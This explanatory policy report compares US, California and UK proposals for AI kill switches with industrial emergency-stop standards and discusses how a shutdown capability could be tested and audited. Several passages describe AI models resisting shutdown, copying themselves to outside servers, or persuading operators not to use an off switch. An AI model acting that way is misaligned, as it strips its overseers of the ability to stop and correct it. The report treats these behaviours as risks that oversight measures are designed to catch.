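Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch on any advanced model sold in the United States. Companies, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The Senate did not vote on the bill's merits, though some accounts call it rejected. Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman, introduced a House version on 24 September,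 ITPro reports.

One advantage of leaving the decision to the company is that it can use the stop channel without waiting for an order from a government office. But a company may hesitate to switch off its main source of income, and nobody outside the company could overrule it.

Two other proposals in Congress are less developed. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on 15 September, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents, which could eventually include the channel rules that the other bills lack. On 19 November three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

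### California's call for verification

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that called for state officials and outside experts to propose a kill switch, this time with an independent organisation verifying its effectiveness "on an ongoing basis" (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"*, 2026). The order did not require any company to build one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*).

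The resulting recommendations came out in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting models down and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* gives the fullest account of the protocols, which developers would draw up with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test them periodically to check that models could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of themselves to other servers. The experts acknowledged that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable.

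Under California's proposal, the developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only in exceptional cases, when the developer could not or would not contain a grave danger. A state order would take effect at once, but officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Developers could ask a court to suspend the order. The state's emergency services office would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance.

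None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, when they return to Sacramento, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with them on the recommendations. Congress could still block state requirements. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas that include third-party audits. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand, but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that the bill's text did not yet reflect this change.

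### Britain's refusal

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported on 14 September that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The title quotes one objection, that Britain would still face superintelligent systems built in the United States. That is a fair objection to a national switch, which could not reach an American data centre, but a weaker one to requiring British operators to be able to stop the systems they run. Less than a month earlier, the National Cyber Security Centre had advised organisations to prepare to stop their own systems, but its guidance is not binding.

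### The rules compared

The table is current as of early December 2026. Its entries for the Emergency Button Act and the California proposals are based on descriptions by their sponsors and the press.

| Text and status | Independence of the channel | Response time | Testing | Who may trigger a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1: current standards | Always available; may share a network | Set by risk assessment | Functional test of the equipment | Anyone at the machine |
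| EU Machinery Regulation: applies from 20 January 2027 | Works in every mode; lost wireless link must not cause a hazard | "As quickly as possible" | Part of the manufacturer's safety assessment | Anyone at the machine; a remote supervisor for autonomous vehicles |
| IEC 61511: current standard | Separate from process control; manual stop bypasses the safety controller | Calculated for each hazard | Regular proof tests | Operators or the automatic system |
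| IEEE 603: binding on newer US reactors | Independent of other systems | Set by the plant's safety analysis | Must be testable | Control room operators or the automatic system |
| Directive 3000.09: 2023 version | None | None | Realistic tests of the whole weapon | Trained operators |
| EU AI Act, Article 14: from December 2027 | None | None | None specific to the stop | People assigned to oversee the system |
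| AI Kill Switch Act: in House committee | None | None | Audit after an order, none before | The company, or the government by order |
| AI Emergency Button Act: blocked in Senate, introduced in House | None described | None described | None described | The company |
| California proposals: not binding | Protocols agreed with cloud providers | State orders take effect at once | Periodic, by independent bodies | The developer, then the state by order |

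### The case for detailed rules

The main argument for detailed rules is that an untested stop may not work. Bureau of AI calls a shutdown order that a company cannot carry out "a paper control". The faulty deadman system on *Deepwater Horizon*, which no regulation had required anyone to test, supports this argument. In October 2010 the US offshore regulator began to require tests of such systems, including one after the equipment reaches the seabed.

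Companies also have less reason to spend money on a stop channel than on the service it would stop. A rule that applies to all of them removes the advantage of not building one. Some of the bill's supporters expect it to help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the kill switch to the brakes that let cars go fast.

Lawmakers can write specific rules, as California did with its 30-second limit on answering first responders' calls about robotaxis. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit for answering a call from the government. It also does not require companies to have someone on duty at night to receive an order, and it provides no way to check that an order is genuine.

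### The case against

The first objection is that AI changes too quickly. Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks.

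In machine safety, a 1997 rule banned networks in category 0 emergency stops. That ban would have excluded designs that engineers now give the highest reliability grade, but the standards bodies replaced it with requirements for results. An AI rule could also set a required result, for example that a company can stop all copies of a model within 60 seconds while its ordinary network is flooded. The company could use any technology that passed the test. Choosing the time limit would be difficult, because regulators have far less experience of AI shutdowns than of machine failures.

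A second objection is that a powerful switch would attract attackers. The bills reduce this danger by having the government send orders to companies instead of connecting directly to their servers. But a forged order could still cause a shutdown, and if every company had to install the same remote switch, one flaw could expose all of them. These risks are reasons to require authentication and let companies choose their own designs, but not reasons to drop the requirement for tests.

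Shutdowns also disrupt hospitals, utilities and other organisations that depend on AI. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by having the department consider gentler measures, including a switch to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Frequent live tests could also be disruptive, though a company that runs a model in several regions can test one region at a time while the others handle its traffic. Such a test would miss faults that appear only when all regions have to stop at once.

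Other critics think a kill switch is the wrong thing to regulate. According to NDTV Profit, Surya Ganguli of Stanford University favours continuous monitoring, layers of verification and automatic tripwires, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, warned that a superintelligent system could talk its operators out of using an off switch. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled kill switches, but the company's co-founder Bill Gates called them "not enough". Gates is right that a switch does not detect anything, and detection was the slow part of the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, but monitoring would have been little use there without a working stop.

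### What counts as a test

California's experts want developers to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A single demonstration would be weak evidence of that ability.

Even the 12 successes out of 12 in the Siemens humanoid trial are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 22 percent. Showing a rate below 1 percent at the same confidence would take 299 successes in a row, or almost 25 years of monthly tests. Regulators would therefore also need to examine the design, as the rocket ranges do, and choose difficult conditions for the few full tests they can run. One test with the login server switched off and the ordinary network flooded would reveal more than several tests under normal conditions.

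The result also depends on who runs the test. Rif Saurous of the AI auditing organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The experts suggested licensing auditors, with licences that could be revoked if they lost their independence, and considering having state officials assign auditors to companies.
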